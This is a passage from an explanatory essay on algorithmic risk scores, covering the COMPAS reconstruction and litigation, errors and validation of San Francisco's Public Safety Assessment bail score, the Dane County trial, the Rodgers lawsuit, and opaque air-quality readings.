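Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people flagged as high-risk who are arrested again, and m is the false negative rate. The score correctly flags p(1 − m) of the group, and for each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − v)/v people. Multiplying these and dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group who are not arrested again, gives the false positive rate. For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

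So ProPublica and Northpointe could both have been right about the numbers while disagreeing about what fairness requires. Publishing the formula would not have settled that disagreement, since anyone with the scores and later arrest records can calculate both measures without it. ProPublica's other claim, that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, depended much more on guesses about how COMPAS worked.

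### Reconstructing the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out parts of COMPAS from ProPublica's data, supplemented with probation records from the county. They started with the formula for violent crime in Northpointe's guide:

**Violent risk score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)**

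Each w is a weight. The weights can differ, and the guide does not give their values. The last three inputs are subscales, which are scores that Northpointe builds from groups of questions. The guide lists the questions but leaves out how the company combines them. Northpointe then converts the raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

Rudin and her colleagues could not simply fit this formula to the data, because they lacked many of the answers. They had eight of the nine items on violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the twelve on work and education. With an ordinary statistical fit, they might have mistaken the effect of a missing answer correlated with age for the effect of age itself.

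They got around this by looking only at the lowest scores. If someone has no criminal history before his current arrest and gives the least risky answers to the other questions, the subscales add nothing and his raw score depends only on age. The lowest raw score at each age should therefore show the effect of age, even if most of the questionnaire is missing. If the guide's formula is right, those lowest scores should lie on a straight line.

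They lay on a curve. From 92 people who seemed to fit the description, Rudin and colleagues estimated how much the violence score falls with each extra year of age:

| Age | Fall in the raw violence score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| About 22 to 34 | 0.070 |
| About 34 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over about 48 | 0.026 |

An extra year of age lowers the score almost eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The effect of age on the general recidivism score varies less, from a drop of 0.056 a year for people under 33 to 0.021 a year for those over 50.

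This matters for ProPublica's statistical model, which sorted defendants into three broad age groups. Black defendants in the data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. If a model underestimates how sharply the score falls with age among the young, part of the effect of age can appear to be an effect of race. Once Rudin and colleagues had subtracted their own age curve, adding race hardly improved their predictions of the rest of the score. For the general score, the typical error of their best model fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

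They also tested a fully transparent rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. By ProPublica's measure, a rule based on age alone is unfair, although COMPAS had larger gaps between the two groups.

This is a good objection to ProPublica's explanation of the gap, but the gap remains. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's comparison of error rates was also invalid, because the reporters evidently accepted age and criminal history as reasons for a difference. A black defendant wrongly labelled high-risk might reply that the label is just as wrong even if his age explains it. Better modelling cannot settle whether a court should accept that explanation, because that is a moral question.

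### Long records and low scores

Rudin and colleagues expected criminal history to explain much of what remained of the scores after they removed the effect of age, but it explained little of either score. This finding is hard to reconcile with *Loomis*, in which the court was reassured by its belief that the scores rested largely on a record the defendant could check.

Rudin and colleagues also identified people with long records and the lowest possible violence score. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Another had nine arrests and a past charge of attempted murder, and the police later charged him with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. The researchers argue that risk factors missing from their data could explain a score that looks too high, but not one that looks too low, because in the guide only the two age inputs reduce a score. They infer that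 someone entered wrong facts about these people or left out their history.

That inference is too confident. If criminal history carries little weight, as their analysis suggests, an older man with a long record could get a low score without any mistake. Giving criminal history so little weight might be a bad way to build a score, but that would be a different fault. The examples are also hand-picked, and some of the low scores may have been reasonable. For example, one man with 24 arrests and a murder charge scored 3, and the only later charge listed for him was petty theft.

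Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify any of this. The criminal records they used might differ from those the county entered into COMPAS, or they might have counted items differently. Scores might depend heavily on answers the researchers lacked, including how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Clerks or software might have calculated some scores inconsistently. An outsider cannot tell these possibilities apart, but Northpointe could probably do so in an afternoon by rerunning a few cases.

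### The company's reply

Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, responded in the same journal in 2020. As Rudin and colleagues quote them, they called the guide's formula "clearly informal" and said that the guide was for practitioners and that a discussion of how the company transforms its variables was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the age curve was real. They replied that the supposedly informal description was an equation, and that a judge or a reporter might read it literally, as a computer science professor had.

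Jackson and Mendoza also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small number of transformed variables. Logistic regression is a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. The violence score uses at most 26 of the questionnaire's 137 items, so critics who called it a model with 137 inputs had exaggerated. Jackson and Mendoza accused Rudin and her colleagues of confusing complexity with secrecy, and pointed out that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables, logic and scoring process.

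Some of the company's technical criticisms had merit. COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had used charges. When they reran the analysis using arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link with criminal history, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal it fully. The claim that COMPAS largely ignores criminal records is therefore the weakest part of their reconstruction. The age curve is better supported, since the company's defence was that the guide had left such details out.

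The reply strengthened the critics' argument about secrecy. If COMPAS is a short logistic regression, it is a black box only because Northpointe refuses to publish it. Giving agencies access does not help defendants, who still do not receive the formula, and it does not ensure that agencies use the right score. Rudin and colleagues report that Broward County was using a COMPAS score meant for parole to decide on pretrial release.

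They ended this part of the exchange on a hopeful note because Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. A patent protects an invention in return for publishing it, so the company could have stopped competitors from using its formula without hiding it from defendants. A year later, Northpointe's lawyers were in federal court trying to stop Rudin from seeing the formula.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

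The usual argument for secrecy is that nobody will pay to develop a model that competitors can copy. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as the product of years of painstaking sociological research and think it reasonable to give the company some protection for that work. But they reject the argument in this field because academics already build simple public models that predict new crimes about as well as COMPAS. With such models available, the justice system doesn't need companies like Northpointe, but a defendant who already has a COMPAS score still needs some way to examine it.

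A trade-secret privilege lets the owner of a formula keep it out of a case altogether. Rebecca Wexler, the lawyer to whom Glenn Rodríguez wrote, argues that criminal courts do not need this privilege because they can issue a protective order instead. The owner then hands over the material, and the court limits who may see it and how they may use it. Part of her evidence is that some vendors already disclose their code. This suggests that disclosure does not have to be ruinous, though the companies that agree to it may be those it would hurt least.

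A protective order also addresses the vendors' strongest argument. Northpointe has a commercial interest in keeping its formula from competitors, and a defendant's expert who may use it only in court is not a competitor. The main difficulty is choosing an expert both sides will trust, as the company's dispute with a group of New York prisoners showed.

### *Flores v. Stanford*

In March 2018, prisoners serving life sentences with the possibility of parole for crimes committed before they turned 18 sued New York's parole commissioners. They argued that the board kept denying them parole because of their original crimes and gave them no real chance to show that they had matured. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the judge dismissed parts of the suit in September 2019 but let the prisoners pursue claims that the board had violated their rights to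 due process and protection from excessive punishment.

COMPAS came into the case because of how it treats youth. American courts regard young offenders as less to blame and more likely to change. But in the guide's formula, a low age at first arrest raises the violence score, and that age stays the same however old the prisoner gets. One of the prisoners, L'Mani Delima, had been convicted at thirteen. At 26 he had a high score for felony violence, and the board had denied him parole three times. The prisoners argued that the commissioners relied on the scores without knowing whether COMPAS made any allowance for youth. Rudin and colleagues had not been able to detect any effect of age at first arrest in the Florida data, so outsiders could not settle the question.

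Northpointe was not a party to the suit, but in February 2021 the court ordered the company to produce the data on past offenders that it used to build COMPAS and to convert raw scores into the results that commissioners see. Northpointe also had to produce the two regression models behind the general and violent recidivism scales. The order did not cover the prison misconduct scale that had counted against Glenn Rodríguez.

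The parties agreed on a protective order with strict terms:

- Only eight named lawyers, acting for the prisoners and the state, could review the material.
- An expert could see it only if Northpointe agreed or the court overruled the company's objection.
- Nobody could show it to the prisoners or discuss it with them.
- Nobody could file it publicly or use it outside the case.
- Everyone had to return or destroy their copies when the case ended.

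Northpointe objected when the prisoners chose Rudin as their expert. According to *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the company claimed that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". It pointed out that she had tried to uncover its formula and had publicly called for the company to go out of business. It also argued that the models hardly mattered to the case, because all the named prisoners except Delima had favourable scores when the board denied them parole.

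The court heard the dispute in September 2021 and ruled for the prisoners. Federal law does not give trade secrets absolute privilege, so the court had to balance the prisoners' need for their chosen expert against the risk of harm to the company. It considered Rudin's review "paramount" to their case. She had never worked for a competitor and did not plan to. She had also agreed to keep the files on one password-protected computer, make no copies, and delete them at the end. The court added some restrictions of its own and found little risk of competitive injury under the combined terms. It distinguished her hostility to COMPAS from competing with it, which is surely right, since otherwise a company could disqualify any expert who had criticised it.

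The ruling supports Wexler's view that a court can protect a formula and still let an opponent examine it, but this remedy can be slow and narrow. Rudin won access three and a half years after the suit began, and the prisoners had private lawyers who could litigate for that long. Such a process would not help a man with a parole hearing in four months. Rudin may use what she learns to help the prisoners in this case, but she cannot publish it, so defendants in Wisconsin and Florida are no better informed than before.

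The suit has not produced a judgment on COMPAS. In February 2023 the court ordered the two sides to discuss a settlement in good faith and refused, for the time being, to let the prisoners sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The two sides were in mediation that May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which last updated its copy of the docket in June 2026, still lists the case as ongoing and records no relief for the prisoners.

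## A mistaken release on bail in San Francisco in 2017, and what bail scores do across whole courts

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Its formula is public, whereas the prisoners in *Flores v. Stanford* needed a court order before one expert could read the COMPAS formula. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a charity, gives the PSA free to any court system that wants it, and by the summer of 2017 two states and 29 counties were using it. That July a San Francisco judge released a man whose score was two points too low, and five days later he took part in a killing.

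### Nine factors and three results

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's information sheet *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists every factor and its points, so the formula was public well before the San Francisco release. According to the foundation, researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and kept the nine factors that best predicted what defendants did after release. Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (2021) gives the number of cases as 750,000. The factors cover the defendant's age, current charge and record, and leave out race, ethnicity and geography.

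Different combinations of the nine factors produce three results:

- The failure-to-appear score runs from 1 to 6 and estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court hearing. Hearings missed in the past two years can add 4 of the 7 possible points.
- The new-arrest score also runs from 1 to 6. It estimates the risk of any arrest before trial, using up to 13 points.
- The violence flag is either present or absent, and marks a higher risk of arrest for a violent offence. It appears when a defendant has at least 4 of 7 possible points, 2 of which come from a violent current charge.

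A hypothetical 19-year-old has one conviction, for a non-violent felony. He has never missed a hearing, has no other case pending, and now faces another non-violent charge. His new-arrest score depends on whether he has served a sentence in jail or prison.

| New-arrest factor | Possible points | No earlier jail sentence | Earlier jail sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
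| Charge already pending at arrest | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 | 0 |
| Hearings missed in past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total points** | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| **Score from 1 to 6** | | 3 | 4 |

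The last row uses the conversion table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the official sheet from the organisation that now promotes the tool. Three or four points give a score of 3, and five or six give a score of 4. In the foundation's national data, 23% of people who scored 3 were arrested again before trial, compared with 30% of those who scored 4.

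An earlier jail sentence does not affect the failure-to-appear score or the violence flag. The 19-year-old's conviction gives him one failure-to-appear point, for a score of 2, and one violence point, which is too few for a flag.

### From scores to a recommendation

The points are the same everywhere, but each place writes its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation. San Francisco introduced the PSA in May 2016. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, describe the procedure the city followed:

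1. Staff calculated the two scores and the violence flag.
2. Some charges, including murder, robbery and carjacking, led straight to "Release Not Recommended". So did a violent charge combined with a violence flag.
3. For everyone else, a grid combined the two scores into one of four recommendations. The mildest was release with court reminders only, followed by release with two phone check-ins a week, then "assertive case management" with four check-ins a week. The strictest was no release.
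4. A second list of charges, including arson and offences involving the use of a weapon, raised the recommendation by one level. A violence flag did the same if the current charge was not violent.

Without the jail sentence, the 19-year-old scores 2 for failure to appear and 3 for new arrest. San Francisco's grid put that combination in the mildest category.

Skog and Lacoe point out that such rules come from how much risk local officials will accept, not from data. One county might refuse to recommend release for a group with a 45% chance of arrest, while another might recommend it with close supervision. The judge can override either recommendation. The foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, has since dropped the "no release" category from the grid it suggests, but San Francisco was still using the older version in 2021.

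### The release of Lamonte Mims

Police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, on 4 July 2017 for possessing a gun while on probation for a felony. The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a non-profit that works for the sheriff, scored him for the court. The ninth question on its form was whether he had served an earlier sentence, and the recorded answer was "no". ABC7 News reported that he had in fact spent three months in jail for violating probation on a burglary conviction in San Mateo.

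According to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*, Mims scored six, which put him in the "orange zone" for release with conditions. The missing jail term would have added two points and put him in the "red zone", meaning no release. The six must be raw points on the new-arrest scale, because only that scale counts an earlier jail term, and six would already be the maximum after conversion. Six points convert to a score of 4 and eight to a score of 5, so the wrong answer lowered his converted score by one.

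At the hearing on 11 July, Judge Sharon Reardon asked the prosecutor for his position on custody. He replied that he had reviewed the PSA and that it "appears to take into consideration all of the materials in my file". He asked only that Mims, if released, report at least four times a week at first. That is the reporting schedule for assertive case management, which the agency had recommended and the judge ordered.

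On the morning of 16 July, Edward French, a 71-year-old film location scout, went to the Twin Peaks viewpoint to photograph the city. Security cameras recorded Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbing him at gunpoint. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*, prosecutors proved at trial that Mims struggled to pull away the camera bag, Decuir shot French through the heart and lung, and Mims took the bag and kicked him as he lay on the ground. Police identified the pair after they robbed two tourists on 28 July.

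A first jury convicted both of armed robbery in 2023 but could not agree on murder, according to SFist's *SF Jury Convicts Two for 2017 Murder of Photographer on Twin Peaks* (2024). A second jury convicted both of first-degree murder in September 2024. The district attorney announced that December that a judge had sentenced them to life in prison without parole.

The pretrial agency had admitted its mistake within weeks of the killing. Its head, Nancy Rubin, wrote to the judges that the agency would not have recommended release if it had done the assessment correctly. Accounts of how the mistake happened differ slightly. ABC7 News reported that Mims "responded" no to the question. Rubin told a reporter for National Public Radio (NPR) that her staff had miscounted the days he had spent in jail, according to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?*,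 a copy of the NPR report. She also promised to retrain staff in the ways jail sentences can appear on a rap sheet, the official record of a person's arrests and convictions. This suggests someone misread the record, whatever Mims may have said.

### How much two points mattered

A correct score would probably have kept Mims in jail on 11 July. In the cases that Skog and Lacoe studied, when the recommendation was against release, San Francisco judges kept 73% of people in custody at or before the first court appearance. A gun charge against a felon on probation might have made a judge more cautious. But Mims might have posted bail later. Of the people who left jail that way, 53% had a recommendation against release.

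The two points mattered so much because they moved him across a cut-off. In San Francisco, 62% of released defendants with a new-arrest score of 4 were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 68% of those who scored 5. A difference of six percentage points therefore separated a recommendation for supervised release from one for detention. In any system with cut-offs, small input errors near the line matter far more than larger errors elsewhere.

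The correct answer also could not have given Mims a violence flag, because an earlier jail sentence does not count towards it. The answer would have put him in a group with more arrests of all kinds, mostly for offences much less serious than murder. French's relatives have good reason to say that the error led to Mims's release, but that does not mean a correct PSA would have identified him as a likely killer.

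The local rules may have been a larger problem than the wrong answer. KTVU reported that the PSA did not count being on probation, or a convicted felon carrying a gun he had not used. San Francisco's own list of charges that raised the recommendation covered using a weapon but not possessing one. In September 2017, two months after the killing, the city added possession of a firearm by a prohibited person, such as a felon, to the charges that automatically produce "Release Not Recommended". It added five more firearm charges in July 2019. If the first change had been in force in July 2017 and police had booked Mims on that charge, he would have received "Release Not Recommended" even with the wrong answer on his form.

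### Why nobody in the courtroom noticed

This case does not fit the complaint about secrecy in Rudin's 2018 preprint. Two years later, in their paper on COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues cited news reports of this killing as an example of a wrong score from a system that was "even transparent". Their argument for simplicity was still reasonable, since a mistake is easier to find among nine answers than among 137. But nobody found this mistake in time, although all the information needed to find it was in the courtroom.

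Rubin said that the agency gave the court the score as part of a larger packet containing the defendant's criminal history and rap sheet. Anyone who compared the rap sheet with the ninth answer could have seen the conflict, and the foundation's sheet showed that the answer was worth two points. Finding the error did not require reconstructing a formula or getting a company's permission.

The people present had little reason to check it, though. The error helped the defence lawyer's client. The prosecutor had the most to gain from finding it, but he accepted the assessment as a summary of his file, which is what a busy lawyer wants from such a form. His office had reason to be more suspicious. Its spokesman, Alex Bastian, told NPR that the calculations "have not been done accurately on many occasions". If prosecutors already knew that, they could have had someone compare the form's nine answers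 with the record before each hearing.

Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, argued that judges find it hard to go against a tool that is "couched in science" because they do not want to seem capricious. San Francisco's judges disregarded the recommendation fairly often, so this is not a general rule. Deference is also a different problem from opacity. A judge could learn to calculate the PSA by hand in an afternoon, although Siddall called it one of the "algorithms that no one really understands".

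The formula's openness was more useful after the killing than before it. KTVU could report which points were missing and how they would have changed the recommendation, without relying on the agency's arithmetic. Glenn Rodríguez, by contrast, had to compare his COMPAS form with other prisoners' forms to find out whether a wrong answer mattered. Tony Ribera, a former San Francisco police chief, could also criticize a specific rule in the formula, which counts ten earlier violent convictions the same as three. But Rubin's staff had the form and the rap sheet, so they could have found the wrong answer even if the points had been secret. Nobody checked until after the killing. A similar mistake in the other direction would keep someone in jail who should have been released, and a reporter would be unlikely to hear of it.

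The tool's promoters have since tightened the rules for using it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, on the ground that people make mistakes, and requires every report to show the answer for each of the nine factors. It also requires continuing checks on accuracy. Automatic scoring prevents arithmetic errors, but it would still have used the wrong answer in Mims's case. Showing the answers is more useful, provided someone compares them with the record.

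### Charges that the police chose

Lum, Boudin and Price looked at another input, the charges police book a person on. Booking officers have wide discretion and almost no oversight. Someone caught with one illegal gun might face charges for three. The district attorney can correct the charges, but this usually takes about 48 hours, while San Francisco aimed to produce a PSA report within 24. Waiting for the corrected charges would keep everyone in jail longer, including the people the tool was supposed to help release quickly.

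The researchers obtained scanned PSA forms for clients of the San Francisco public defender, where Boudin worked, from mid-2016 to mid-2017. After they removed duplicates and incomplete records, 1,916 remained. They wrote a program that applied the city's rules, and its recommendation matched the one on the form in 97.4% of cases. Most mismatches came from one square of the grid, where staff had to make an extra judgement and seem to have interpreted the instructions differently.

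They then reran the program using only the charges that ended in a conviction, which was possible for the 88.3% of records in which every charge had been settled.

| Result | Using booking charges | Using conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Charge led straight to "Release Not Recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Charge or flag raised the recommendation one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

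In 27.4% of cases, or roughly 460 people, charges that never led to a conviction had made the recommendation stricter. Some of those people were probably guilty of what the police first alleged, because prosecutors drop charges in plea deals and juries may acquit for lack of proof. The researchers also left out convictions on charges from other cases in the same plea deal, which would make the figure too high. But people jailed before trial are more likely to plead guilty, so a strict recommendation might help produce the conviction that seems to justify it, which would make the figure too low.

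Unproven charges led directly to "Release Not Recommended" for 24.5% of black defendants and 18.1% of others. But they made the final recommendation stricter for almost the same share of each group, 27.2% of black defendants and 27.5% of others. Black defendants more often started in one of the two strictest categories, where an extra charge could make little or no difference. A city that made its grid more lenient could therefore create a racial gap in final recommendations that had not appeared under the stricter grid.

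Most of this effect came from San Francisco's local rules, not from the nine-factor formula. The failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores do not use the current charge. Lum and colleagues also noted that openness carries a risk, because an officer who knows which charges trigger a recommendation against release can choose one of them when the facts are ambiguous. They suggested tracking how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges.

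Their study does not show how often staff make mistakes like the one on Mims's form. It took the two scores as given and checked only the later steps, so it would have missed a misread rap sheet. Skog and Lacoe also used the scores staff had recorded.

### What happened after release

California requires its counties to test their pretrial scores against local results every three years. Skog and Lacoe ran San Francisco's first test under this law on 9,881 cases from May 2016 to the end of 2019 in which the defendant was free for at least part of the time before the case ended. Police rearrested the defendant in 55% of these cases, and did so for a violent offence in 18% of them. The defendant missed at least one hearing in 49% of the cases.

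The new-arrest score ranked people in the right order, but the actual rates were far higher than earlier tests had suggested.

| New-arrest score | Cases | New arrest, San Francisco 2016–2019 | New arrest, 2016 test on older San Francisco data | New arrest, national data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,294 | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,872 | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 2,362 | 55% | 21% | 23% |
| 4 | 2,612 | 62% | 27% | 30% |
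| 5 | 1,067 | 68% | 31% | 48% |
| 6 | 674 | 74% | 37% | 55% |

Defendants with the lowest score in San Francisco were about as likely to be arrested again as defendants who scored 4 in the national data. Part of the gap arises because the 2016 test counted only arrests in San Francisco, while Skog and Lacoe counted arrests anywhere in California. But a judge who relied on the national figures would have greatly underestimated how many defendants the police would arrest again.

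The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a score ranks people. For new arrests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again scored higher than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In San Francisco, the AUC was 0.62 for the new-arrest scale, 0.63 for the failure-to-appear scale, and 0.66 for the points used to set the violence flag. Skog and Lacoe call these results fair to good by the standards of the field.

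Judges see only the flag, not the violence points, and the flag's AUC was 0.57. Police later arrested 36% of flagged defendants for a violent offence, compared with 16% of the rest. But nearly eight times as many defendants had no flag, and they accounted for about 1,400 of the roughly 1,800 cases with a new violent arrest. A judge who detained everyone with a flag would therefore have prevented less than a quarter of those cases.

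The PSA's definition of violence is also broader than California's. It covers any offence in which a person causes or attempts to cause physical injury, including misdemeanor battery. The 18% figure therefore includes more than shootings and serious assaults, and it counts arrests rather than convictions.

The news coverage blurred these distinctions. Sierra (2021) reported in *55% of alleged criminals released in San Francisco reoffended before trial* that 74% of the city's "most violent offenders" had committed new crimes. That figure is the rate of arrest for any offence among people with a new-arrest score of 6, many of whom had no violence flag or violent charge. She also wrote that judges released people against the recommendation in nearly 30% of cases, but the study's 27% figure covers only cases where the recommendation was against release.

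A few weeks earlier, the sheriff's office had given city supervisors a much better picture, saying that fewer than 10% of the most violent defendants had committed new crimes. The supervisors later approved an $18.7 million contract for the pretrial programme. The office had counted new charges quarter by quarter, while Skog and Lacoe followed each case to its end and counted arrests. A defendant who waits a year for trial can go three quarters without an arrest and still be arrested in the fourth. Both sets of figures could be accurate, but the quarterly ones did not show how many people were arrested or charged at any point before trial.

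Skog and Lacoe also tested whether each scale was calibrated across groups. The new-arrest score was calibrated by race but not by sex. The failure-to-appear score was not calibrated by race. Among people who scored from 2 to 4, black defendants were 5 to 16 percentage points more likely to attend all their hearings than white defendants with the same score. Among people without a violence flag, 20% of black defendants and 13% of white defendants had a new arrest for violence.

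These results cover only people who were released. Another 3,530 people stayed in jail until their cases ended, and 31% of them had a violence flag, compared with 12% of those released. Nobody knows how many of those detained would have committed crimes if judges had released them.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the PSA, says in *The Public Safety Assessment* (2020) that studies in New Jersey, New Mexico, North Carolina and Texas showed the tool to be a "valid" predictor, meaning that outcomes got worse as scores rose. A score can pass that test and still be a poor guide to individual cases. In their comparison with other places, Skog and Lacoe report an AUC of only 0.55 for the violence scale in Harris County, Texas, and say that the scale had no predictive value there.

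### Judges with and without the score

The San Francisco studies show how well the tool predicted events, but not whether it improved decisions. Testing that requires comparing the tool with what judges do on their own. When the tool recommended release, San Francisco judges still kept the person in jail beyond the first court appearance in 30% of cases. Some of those decisions may have been wise, since a judge can know things that the tool's nine factors leave out, but the study could not test this.

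A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, directly compared court hearings with and without the PSA. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the PSA and its recommendation to the commissioner, the official who decides on release, in a randomly chosen half of first court hearings. Commissioners could release people on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or demand cash bail. Because the hearings were chosen at random, any large difference in results should have come from the PSA.

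Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in which the score could have affected the outcome. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

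Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. The table compares decisions for people with a new-arrest score of 5.

| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
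| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes did not improve results. Across all cases, 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were accused of new crimes before their cases ended, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparity.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where the share who missed a hearing rose only slightly with the score. The other is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave well under cash bail and badly without it. If that is right, even a perfect score would have achieved little, because commissioners were using it to decide whether to require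 cash bail, which seldom changed what people did.

Their conclusion that the tool "simply had no effect" is a little too strong, since a trial can miss a small effect. Dane County was also choosing between kinds of bail, whereas San Francisco was choosing between release and detention, which can physically keep someone from committing a crime outside jail. Even so, the trial is better evidence than the claim in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* that the PSA, "in combination with other pretrial improvements", is associated with better outcomes. If a court introduces a score at the same time as text-message reminders and new supervision staff, any improvement might come entirely from the other changes.

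### The Rodgers family's lawsuit

In New Jersey, June Rodgers sued the Arnold Foundation, which created the PSA, after her son Christian was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a state court had released days earlier under a system that used the tool. She sued under the state's Products Liability Act, which makes a manufacturer or seller strictly liable for certain defective products. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless, unlike the Australian councils, which had to prove this in their negligence claim against S&P. Rodgers also sued two state officials and the PSA's chief architect, but the appeal concerned only the foundation.

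The federal district court dismissed her claim in June 2019, according to Decker's *Third Circuit Weighs In on Strict Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. She appealed, and three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal in March 2020. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Judge Krause (2020) explained that the PSA was not a "product". The Act does not define the word, so the court used a standard legal definition, under which a product is physical property distributed commercially or something closely analogous to it.

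The PSA met neither part of that definition. The district court had found that the foundation did not distribute it commercially, and Rodgers had not challenged this on appeal. The appeals court also held that a formula for estimating risk is information or guidance, not a physical thing, and that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Rodgers argued that the PSA's defects made New Jersey's release system unsafe, but Krause replied that the Act covers defective products, not everything that causes harm.

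The first reason protects a charity that gives its formula away, but might not protect a company that charges for one. The second would protect such a company too, whether or not its formula was secret. The decision is not binding in later cases, and the court did not consider whether someone could sue the maker of a score for negligence.

The appeal court also did not rule on the district court's other reason for dismissal, that Rodgers had not plausibly alleged that the PSA caused her son's death. Causation would be a serious obstacle in most such cases, because a judge decides whether to release the defendant and is free to reject the recommendation.

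## Air-quality readings that called smoky air good, 2018 to 2026

An air-quality reading goes directly to the phone of someone deciding whether to go for a run, without an intermediary like the judge who can reject a bail score. That person usually sees a number, a colour and a word such as "good". In August 2018, while large wildfires burned in northern California, some people in Sacramento thought Google's reading was much too favourable for the air around them. Rudin's 2018 preprint lists the episode among the harms of opaque models, but published accounts conflict on how Google arrived at the number, so it is unclear whether the episode belongs there.

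### From smoke to a number on a phone

The main danger in wildfire smoke is PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to enter the bloodstream. Agencies measure it in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). RT Magazine's *LA Wildfire Data Reveal Extent of Air Quality Impacts* compares the main sources of data. Government monitors are accurate but sparse. Cheap sensors that anyone can put up outside a house cover more places but are less precise. Satellites show where smoke has spread, but not always how much has reached the ground.

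Cheap sensors are less precise partly because many of them count particles, whereas official monitors measure particle mass. According to Google's help page on its readings, converting a count into a mass requires the particles' density, which differs between smoke and dust. High humidity can also distort the result.

For places between monitors, Google either shows the latest measurement from the nearest station or uses a model that estimates each pollutant on a grid of squares 500 metres wide. The model combines ground measurements with satellite data, weather, traffic, land cover, and models of how smoke and other pollution spread. Google calls the government stations the most trusted layer of data and says that the model weighs the layers "in a sophisticated way", but it does not give the weights. Outsiders therefore cannot redo the calculation, which makes the model a black box by Rudin's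 definition.

The last step converts concentrations into the Air Quality Index (AQI), the US scale that runs from good to hazardous. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the breakpoints between categories and tightened several of them for PM2.5 in 2024, so a concentration of 10 µg/m³ was rated "good" in 2018 but is rated "moderate" now.

| Category | AQI | PM2.5 since 2024 (µg/m³) | PM2.5 in 2018 (µg/m³) |
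|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0–9.0 | 0–12.0 |
| Moderate | 51–100 | 9.1–35.4 | 12.1–35.4 |
| Unhealthy for sensitive groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 | 35.5–55.4 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–125.4 | 55.5–150.4 |
| Very unhealthy | 201–300 | 125.5–225.4 | 150.5–250.4 |
| Hazardous | 301 and over | 225.5 and over | 250.5 and over |

Within a category, the AQI rises in a straight line with the concentration C:

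**AQI = lowest AQI in the category + (C − lowest concentration in the category) × (AQI range ÷ concentration range)**

At 15.8 µg/m³, for example, the AQI is 51 + (15.8 − 9.1) × 49 ÷ 26.3, or 63.

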